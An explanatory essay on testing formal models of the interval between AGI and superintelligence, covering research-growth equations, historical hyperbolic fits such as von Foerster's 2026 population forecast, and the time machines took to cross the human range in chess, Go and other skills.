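# Testing formal models of the time between AGI and superintelligence

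## What the models claim and what it means to test one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as human experts can. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Computer scientists were writing equations for it by the 1980s, and economists and AI researchers have added many more since 2023. These models take a few numbers as inputs, including how quickly AI software improves and how much harder each further improvement is to find, and output the number of months or years between AGI and superintelligence. Nobody has observed that interval, so the forecasts can't yet be checked against what happened.

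Definitions of AGI differ slightly. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that matches a human professional on roughly 100% of cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The time to superintelligence is longer when measured from the professional's level than from the 99th percentile. Most of the equations require only AI that has taken over AI research, which could come sooner than AGI because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

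I. J. Good, a British mathematician, made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design even better machines, and there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good left one step implicit, which is that each better machine has to design a still better one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unquestionably", because each round of design may bring less improvement than the last if improvements get harder to find, or some input that AI cannot replace may hold everything else back. Good argued that a feedback loop would exist but gave no argument about its strength, which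 the models are meant to quantify.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made takeoff speed a standard term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to the point when it could automate 100%. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He starts before human-level AI because he thinks the larger disagreement is about that earlier period. He also guesses that Bostrom's interval would last less than a year, arguing that AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

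### The standard equation

Davidson describes takeoff time as distance divided by average speed. Most of the work lies in the speed, and for that the recent models mostly borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises an economy's productivity. The AI version tracks the software level, written A: how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power yields. Researchers usually measure it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given result. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case. Between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. (Effective compute, a term that many of the models use, is physical computing power multiplied by A.)

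The speed at which A rises, dA/dt, depends on how much research effort goes in, written E, and on how high A already stands:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research output responds to more research effort at one time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. Ord explains values below 1 as a "stepping-on-toes effect", since people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". Dividing both sides by A makes β easier to read:

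growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A research team of fixed size could sustain the same percentage growth forever if β = 0, but its percentage growth would halve every time A doubled if β = 1. For any β above zero, the team has to keep adding researchers to hold percentage growth steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have had to do this.

Up to this point E comes from outside the equation, because companies hire people. Full automation changes that. Once AI systems do all the research, a higher A brings more research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe two ways in which this could happen. If A rises because models become cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more automated researchers on the same chips. If A rises because training becomes more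 efficient, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the gain in quality is worth a proportional gain in numbers. They call that assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA for some constant k, as long as the stock of computing power stays fixed. Putting kA in place of E, and folding the constants into one constant c, gives

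growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The quantity λ − β is the acceleration exponent. When A doubles, the automated workforce also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the easier improvements have been used up, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if β is larger. Returns to research, written r, is the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with everyone else's, although his borderline is also 1. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

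Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time. The equation includes only diminishing returns. It also has no ceiling, so with a positive exponent A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. People who use such models expect them to stop matching reality before then, but disagree about how much A would grow first.

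### From an exponent to a number of months

Each time the software level A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Ord retells an extreme case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through in 1985. Suppose that AI supplies all the labour for making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then also doubles the researchers' speed, so the next doubling takes half as long, which corresponds to an acceleration exponent of 1. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete at the end of year four.

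For other exponents, write q for 2^−(λ−β) and D for the length of the first doubling. Then n doublings take

D × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = D × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

or simply n × D when the exponent is zero.

Take a first doubling of 4.5 months and nine doublings to go, which together raise A 512-fold, somewhat less than the GPT-2 measure rose between 2019 and 2026. Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 0.39, from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of another team's estimates for three subfields of AI research. That makes q about 0.76. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the next 2.6, the ninth is over in about two weeks, and the total comes to about 17 months. With an exponent of 0 every doubling takes 4.5 months and the total is about 40. With an exponent of −0.2 the doublings lengthen until the ninth takes more than a year, and the total is about 75 months. The same formula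 gives the figures for eighteen doublings:

| Acceleration exponent | Length of the ninth doubling | Nine doublings | Eighteen doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 40 months | 81 months |
| −0.2 | 13.6 months | 75 months | 337 months |

Calculating a length of time from this formula requires a starting speed, an exponent and a distance to superintelligence. The distance matters little only if the exponent is clearly positive and stays there. At an exponent of 0.39, doubling the distance adds less than two months, because all the later doublings, however many there are, fit into the time left before month 19. At an exponent of −0.2, doubling the distance adds almost 22 years.

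The short doublings in the first row are somewhat doubtful. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, and at an exponent of 0.39 every doubling after the second is shorter than that. The calculation therefore assumes that companies can turn new ideas into better automated researchers without waiting for a full training run, or that training runs will get shorter. Chan and colleagues mention workarounds, such as improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. Ord builds his whole paper on the delay caused by training runs, which leads him to different equations.

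The predicted time is proportional to the length of the first doubling. The figure of 4.5 months is an estimate of how long software improvements alone currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for recent years that include a threefold yearly gain for the first phase of training (a doubling every 7.6 months) and a tenfold yearly gain for the entire process (a doubling every 3.6 months). All of these estimates cover a period when humans still did much of the research, and full automation would presumably bring a jump in speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands. If the jump made the first doubling ten times shorter, predicted times of 17 and 75 months would fall to 1.7 and 7.5 months.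 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore treats the initial speed-up from automation as a separate parameter, alongside the returns to research, the distance to the limits of what software can do, and the diminishing returns to researchers who work in parallel.

The distance from AGI to superintelligence is the hardest of these to determine. Chan and colleagues use nine doublings in their calculation because, at an exponent of 0.39, that is enough to make progress more than ten times as fast as at the start. They don't offer it as an estimate of the distance. Possibly no number of doublings would be enough. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of system excel at tasks where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI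 gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but improves much less across the broad range of economically valuable work. A could then grow rapidly for years without AI reaching superintelligence, which by definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Four things people call a test

Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model agrees with existing data. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calculate the returns to research as the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs. They take both to triple each year, so they set the ratio at 1. The figure for research inputs is partly an assumption, because companies do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Calibration is legitimate, but a model with several adjustable parameters will usually fit a smooth historical curve, so the fit is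 weak evidence that the equation is right.

A backtest runs the model from a past date, using only the information available then, and compares the output with what happened next. This can expose a model that is badly wrong, but the people who run the test already know the outcome. Even if they keep later data out of the parameters, they may have chosen the form of the equation because it fits the last ten years of data.

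Scoring a forecast made in advance removes that worry, because anyone can compare the author's dated predictions with what happened. But nobody can score it until those dates pass, and a forecast can also be too wide to test well. Davidson's simulation put the 10th and 90th percentiles for the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks at 0.8 and 12.5 years, and few outcomes would count strongly against a range that wide.

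The remaining option is to test one component of the model on its own. A natural candidate is the link from research effort to progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, propose a minimum standard for relying on a measure of research effort. The equation that includes the measure should fit the data significantly better than the same equation with λ = 0, in which effort makes no difference. They report that often no measure of effort meets this standard. It is more likely that the available records are too short and too noisy to show how much research matters than that research does not matter. These data problems limit what a component test can show.

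### What the data could determine

A parameter is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine its value. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same sort will not help, however carefully someone collects it. The standard equation has exactly this trouble. Suppose that A has grown for years at a steady rate g_A, while research effort has grown at a steady rate g_E. For the growth of A to hold steady, the push from the extra effort, λ × g_E, has to cancel the drag from harder problems, β × g_A. It follows that

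g_A / g_E = λ / β = r

So a researcher can get r by dividing one growth rate by another, as Cunningham and colleagues do, but can't determine λ and β separately from a record of steady growth. The pair that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 with β = 1.01, gives an r of about 1.39, as do λ = 1 with β = 0.72 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.36. These pairs have acceleration exponents of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.14, and nine doublings from the same start take 17, 21 and 28 months respectively. As λ shrinks further with r fixed, the total rises towards 40 months. If the equation is right, a researcher with a perfect record of steady growth could therefore tell whether fully automated research accelerates, but not by how much.

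A λ of 1.40 is odd in itself, because it would mean that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times the progress. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, based on the stepping-on-toes argument.

Separating λ from β requires a period in which effort jumped or stalled and growth had time to respond. AI has had few such periods. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady, which makes r easier to estimate but doesn't help separate λ from β. Companies also hired researchers and bought chips over the same years, so a statistical estimate may credit researchers with gains that the chips made possible. Chan and colleagues expect this to push estimates of r upward, which would make growth with fixed computing power look more explosive than it would be.

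The choice of scale causes a further problem. Erdil and colleagues warn that, for a given record of efficiency, it may be unclear whether A should stand for the number itself, its logarithm or its exponential. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is wrong, but the parameter values depend on which one is used.

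All of this concerns the years before AGI, for which there are at least some data. For the interval itself the difficulty is more basic, and Ord's general formula for the time taken shows where it lies. Write f(A) for the speed of improvement at software level A. A small step up takes the size of the step divided by the speed at that level, and the whole climb is the sum of the steps:

interval = ∫ dA / f(A), from the level of AGI to the level of superintelligence

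All observations of f come from below the level of AGI, but the integral contains only values from above it. The assumed form of the equation connects the two. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about that form, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence for one and a measured slowing as some evidence against. Chan and colleagues have a related doubt about the standard equation, because researchers have checked it against historical growth rates of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve double-digit rates or much higher. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, because computation has physical limits, but they do not claim to know when.

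People can check the parts of a model that already operate (the present speed of software progress, the response to more research effort, the rate at which problems get harder) and its predictions for years that have since passed. Davidson starts measuring takeoff when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which is before AGI, so some of his model's predictions can be tested while there is still time to learn from the results. A model that starts at AGI offers no such predictions unless it is published with a forecast of the path to AGI. A wrong prediction about the years before AGI shows that some part of the model is faulty, but a correct one is weaker evidence because it can't distinguish the model from rivals that diverge from it only later.

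## Accelerating curves fitted to history, and the choice of equation

No forecast of takeoff has reached its end date yet, but a population forecast based on the same kind of equation has. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The year was a serious estimate based on an equation and data. The exact day was partly a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

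In most species, crowding lowers the growth rate. Von Foerster's team argued that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population could be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

growth rate of N = a × N^(1/k)

The power 1/k has the same role here as the acceleration exponent λ − β in the standard equation for AI research. For any positive k the solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date t₀:

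N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The team fitted the three constants by least squares to 24 published estimates of world population, dating from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They got k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Since k is so close to 1, the population in billions is about 179 divided by the number of years left until t₀, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. In 1960, 67 years before t₀, the curve gave a population of 2.8 billion, which would double in about 34 years.

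The article also contained a kind of backtest. Von Foerster's team calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, if each had applied the same equation to the population evidence of the time. But the team chose the equation after seeing all the data, which is the weakness of most backtests.

### How the forecast failed

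SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that critics wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The curve nevertheless predicted population well for about three decades. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography lists two later checks in the same journal, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. In a 2026 essay reported by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

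The table compares the 1960 curve at the middle of each year with United Nations estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

SciTechDaily dates the crossing to around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still above the curve in 1994. The difference hardly matters given the uncertainty in population estimates. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts world population at about 8.3 billion a month before the predicted date. The day passed without incident.

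The prediction failed because birth rates fell. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), puts the peak of the population growth rate in the early 1960s, a few years after von Foerster's article came out. The average number of children per woman then fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The relationship between the population N and its growth rate changed from positive to negative, with the growth rate falling as N kept rising.

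The growth rate fell behind the 1960 curve well before the population total did. On that curve, the annual growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, or 1.9% in the mid-1970s. Actual growth fell below that rate at about the same time. At the 1987 check, population was still ahead of the curve, but it was growing about 1.8% a year and the curve required 2.5%. The total was still ahead only because growth had been faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone testing a takeoff model against a record of AI capability could miss a similar slowdown by checking only the level of capability and not its growth rate.

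Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have forecast today's population for the year 1000. The stated error of 5.5 years does not cover this kind of mistake, because it measures only the scatter of the data around an assumed equation. The date also depends on which hyperbola is fitted. The interactive page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests a singularity around 2100, with k = 1.17, as another reasonably good fit.

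### World output and the size of the exponent

Von Foerster's team had only a loose argument for why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise one in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, technology advances at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people, and before industrialisation, population grew until income per head was back near subsistence, so each advance in technology led to a larger population. Together, these two steps make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is almost exactly von Foerster's fitted equation.

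Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. In his basic regression, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If the idea is right, larger regions should have made more inventions and so become more densely populated. By about 1500, the Old World had almost five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia fewer than 0.03. The few inhabitants of Flinders Island, off Tasmania, had died out by then.

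The regional comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of one long curve, but it has only a handful of data points, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals suitable for farming. The world regression has more points, but they are less independent than they look. World population grew slowly and stayed below a billion until about 1800, so most of the information about the slope comes from a single episode, the last two centuries. Extended to 8.3 billion people, the slope implies growth of more than 4% a year, while actual growth is now below 1%. Kremer expected people to have fewer children once incomes rose far enough, which would explain such a slowdown, and with that addition his model no longer predicts that population goes to infinity.

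The feedback loop broke at the step from more output to more people. People interested in takeoff study this history because AI might restore that step. A company that can buy chips and run automated researchers on them can turn output into research effort without waiting for the population to grow. The long record may support the idea that more minds produce faster progress, but it contains no information about how fast progress becomes when companies can add minds this way.

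*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman's 2020 paper for Open Philanthropy, fitted an equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than to population. A plague or an early invention affects output for centuries, but earlier fits had treated each gap between data and curve as unrelated to the others. In Roodman's equation, random shocks continually push output up or down, and later growth starts from the new level. When he fitted it to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the growth rate rose with output to the power of about 0.55. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the depletion of natural resources.

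The slowdown since about 1970 is hard to reconcile with that date. If the growth rate g rises with output to the power B, the time left until infinity is

time left = 1 / (B × g)

With B = 0.55 and 28 years to go, a smooth curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output was growing by about 3%, down from about 5% in the 1960s. A model with random shocks allows for half a century of slower growth by chance, which makes it more realistic and also harder to refute.

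The early data are a bigger problem for the exponent. Nobody measured world output for most of those 12,000 years, so researchers multiply rough population estimates by a guess at average income. Suppose output was growing by 0.1% a year in the year 1. By the formula above, output would have become infinite in about 1001 with an exponent of 1, which did not happen, and in about 2001 with an exponent of 0.5. If growth was instead 0.05%, the rate on von Foerster's curve, an exponent of 1 also gives about 2001. Halving the assumed growth rate in the year 1 therefore raises the exponent needed to reach the same date from 0.5 to 1.

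William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, avoided the ancient data by testing the mechanism on modern data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argues that very rapid progress in computing need not speed up the whole economy. If computing gets cheaper and people spend a shrinking share of their income on it, overall growth increasingly depends on the sectors that improve slowly. Growth accelerates only if computing replaces other goods and services easily enough for its share of spending to rise. On the production side, machines must likewise replace labour easily enough for capital's share of income to rise. Nordhaus derived a set of indicators from these conditions, including the spending share of information goods, capital's share of income and productivity growth, and checked them mostly against American data.

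Most of the indicators failed. Where one was moving in the required direction, extrapolation put the crossing point about a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His approach can detect a missing step in the feedback loop, which a fitted curve cannot. But it assumes that machines will go on replacing labour about as easily as they have so far, and AGI would presumably change that. His data also end before companies began using large language models widely, and AI research could speed up inside a few companies long before the shares of national income changed.

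### Borrowing the exponent for AI

"Hyperbolic takeoff" (2022), by contrast, applies the historical exponent directly to AI. It argues that because the exponent has no units, it would be the same if all of human history had run a thousand times faster, even though the growth rates would differ. Other intelligent systems that improve themselves might therefore share the exponent, which would leave only the speed to estimate from AI.

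The calculation treats AI's annual revenue as a stand-in for what AI systems produce. Let I be that revenue as a fraction of gross world product, and R the annual investment in improving AI, also as a fraction. Before AGI, investment drives the improvement:

dI/dt = s × R^1.5

After AGI, the output of AI systems replaces R. The estimate of s used round numbers for 2021 and 2022: revenue rising from $50 billion to $60 billion, investment of $100 billion, and a world economy of about $100 trillion. As fractions of the world economy, I rose by 0.0001 in a year in which R was 0.001, which gives s = 0.0001 / 0.001^1.5, or about 3.2 per year. If the world then devoted its entire output to improving AI, the time to infinity would be 1 / (0.5 × 3.2) years, or about eight months, and gross world product would first double after about 70 days.

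One reservation about the estimate is that nobody could spend the whole world economy on AI, because the prices of chips and skilled labour would rise. A realistic limit might be 10% to 20%. Using probability distributions for all the inputs gave a median of three months, with a 25% chance of less than one month and a 25% chance of more than one year. Using the AGI dates that users of the forecasting site Metaculus then expected made these times about three times longer. All of these are times until economic output becomes mathematically infinite, which isn't the same milestone as superintelligence.

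The result depends heavily on the borrowed exponent, which enters the calculation twice. Repeating the arithmetic with other values gives:

| Exponent | Time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 6 weeks |
| 1 (close to von Foerster's) | under 4 days |

Both 0.5 and 1 are consistent with what is known of ancient growth rates, so history does not narrow the answer much. The claim that AI shares humanity's exponent is also only an assumption, because human history provides little evidence about how fast improvements in AI software get harder to find.

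### Acceleration without a singularity

All of these curves reach infinity because of a choice that their authors made before looking at any data. Ord calls attention to it in his 2026 paper. When the speed of improvement is a power of the current level,

dA/dt = k × A^r

growth is exponential at r = 1 and slower than exponential below that. At any r above 1 it is hyperbolic, with a singularity. There is nothing in between. (This is Ord's r, 1 + λ − β, and not the returns to research, λ/β.) A researcher who fits this equation to data that accelerate at all will therefore always find a date on which A becomes infinite.

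Other equations accelerate without one. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than any exponential. Each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under a power law it would multiply the rate by a fixed factor. The solution is a double exponential, in which the number of doublings completed grows exponentially but A is finite at every date.

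A general condition separates the two cases. A singularity exists only if Ord's integral for the time taken stays finite when it runs from a starting level A₀ all the way to infinity:

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity, is finite

The speed of improvement, f(A), must also stay positive throughout. For f(A) = A^(1+B), with B above zero, the integral is 1 / (B × A₀^B), which is finite. For f(A) = A log A, it is log(log A), which grows without limit, though very slowly. Improvement can still be very fast in the second case. With time in years, a process that follows dA/dt = A log A and starts at A = 2.7 passes 10^100 in less than five and a half years.

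Ord suggests that this equation could plausibly arise if each automated researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. With A researchers, the total contribution is then A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. Ord concedes that smooth equations like these leave only a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of that range.

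The choice of scale matters less here than it does for estimating returns. If A reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so choosing between them does not affect whether there is a singularity. The choice of scale can matter when the quantity being measured has a natural maximum. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%. He applies the same reasoning to AI time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but not necessarily unlimited intelligence.

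### What a finite record can show

A small calculation illustrates how hard it is to tell the equations apart. Suppose the true law is a power law with an acceleration exponent of 0.1, and that A starts at 1 and at first doubles once a year. This curve reaches infinity after 14.4 years. Now suppose a researcher has five years of perfect data and fits a rival equation from the A log A family, choosing its two constants so that the curve matches the data at the start, after two and a half years and after five.

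| Year | Power law | A log A type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 135,000 | 47,000 |
| 14 | 2 million billion | 94 million |
| 14.4 | infinite | about 250 million |

Over the five years, A grows 70-fold, yet the two curves stay within about 0.7% of each other, and their growth rates at the end differ by less than 2%. Estimates of the yearly gain in AI training efficiency currently disagree by a factor of three or more, so no real data series could tell the curves apart. Even after ten years, the curves differ by less than a factor of three, which is less than two doublings out of almost twenty.

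How much the choice of equation matters depends on the distance between AGI and superintelligence, which nobody knows either. If superintelligence lay at A = 10,000, the two equations would give almost the same date. If it lay at A = 10¹⁵, one would give a date during year 14 and the other a date several years later.

Rising growth rates alone are therefore weak evidence for a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone used to the economic models might call that hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but remains finite at any finite time.

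### The time round the loop

Ord's other objection applies to all smooth equations, which assume that every improvement immediately helps to make the next one. Real improvements come in steps, because a team must design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, after the term in population studies for the average age of parents when their children are born.

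A singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, or if it can shrink but has a minimum above zero, because only a finite number of loops then fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the lengths of the loops must have a finite sum. Solomonoff's doublings meet this condition because each takes half as long as the one before. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. The gain per loop matters much less. It can even get smaller each time, provided that the total gain has no upper limit.

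Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. If each loop brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero even though the loops never get shorter.

Growth can still be very fast when each improvement loop takes a fixed time. Under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², which corresponds to an acceleration exponent of 1, A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead take effect only once every three months, A reaches 3.7 after one year, about 3,200 after two years, and 2.6 million one loop later. The delay prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time and lengthens the time for nine doublings from just under 12 months to 24. But the later jumps become too large for society to respond to between one model and the next.

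There is little evidence on how long the loops take. Ord gives order-of-magnitude estimates of decades to replace the current method of printing circuits on chips, months to design a better process for the first phase of training, and seconds to rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and instructions. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else changes. Training is the most important loop for the software models, and a run can currently take three months or more. AI might shorten it, for example by making each generation quicker to train than the last. Ord thinks training time is very unlikely to fall all the way to zero, but he has no measurements of where it would stop falling.

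Von Foerster's critics raised much the same objection. *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) retells their argument that a human population cannot double in less than nine months. They were right, but the doubling time on the 1960 curve did not fall below nine months until about May 2025. By then the curve gave a population of around 120 billion and had been too high for three decades. Something else had broken the feedback long before the minimum generation time could. The same might happen with AI, in which case a measured minimum training time would give only an upper limit on how explosive the growth could be.

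If generation time turns out to be the limit, Ord expects progress to begin at the steady percentage rate of human research. It would then accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time could get no shorter, and level off as the remaining improvements ran out. A hyperbola might fit the accelerating phase very well but mispredict the later phases. Anticipating the change would require tracking generation time separately from the gain per generation. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the first phase of training and for the later phase in which models learn from automatically graded tasks.

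## How long machines took to pass through the human range in single skills

In some individual skills, machines have already gone from ordinary human level to well above the best human. Chess programs, for example, once played like beginners and now easily beat the world champion. The dates of these transitions are the closest thing we have to a direct observation of the interval between AGI and superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has published dates for several skills. The table adds forecasting, where machines entered the human range recently and have not yet passed through it.

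| Skill | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beats novices, about 1956 | Level with the best player, 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beats recent learners, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | 20 years |
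| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | 20 years |
| Image classification | Better than casual volunteers, 2012 | Better than a trained volunteer, 2015 | 3 years |
| Forecasting | Clearly behind a team of professionals, mid-2025 | Statistically level with the team, 2026 | about 1 year |

Chess and Go are the only cases that end with a machine better than every human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from a program with an Elo rating of around 800, a figure from an old graph that gives no source. It measures to the point when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. Deep Blue's more famous win over Kasparov in 1997 was a single match, which doesn't establish who was stronger overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance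 range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played in human tournaments. The end date is firmer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version had beaten the May version in 89 out of 100 games.

In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) notes that Chinook took the title without ever beating him. In StarCraft, the results of DeepMind's AlphaStar fall further short of showing that a machine had passed the best humans. The professional it beat 5–0 was apparently 13th in that year's championship standings (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). A later version could defeat 99.8% of players, which still leaves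 out the very best (Fortune, *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2*, 2019). Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa judges that complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

The human baselines for judging images are weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people, the researchers and some friends, had a median error rate of 19%. The upper baseline is the 5.1% error rate of an annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Programs' error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Nobody competes seriously at this task, so the best possible human score might be much better, in which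 case programs would take longer to cross the human range. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding todays AI* (2024) reports that humans still outperformed such models in real applications, despite the models' test results.

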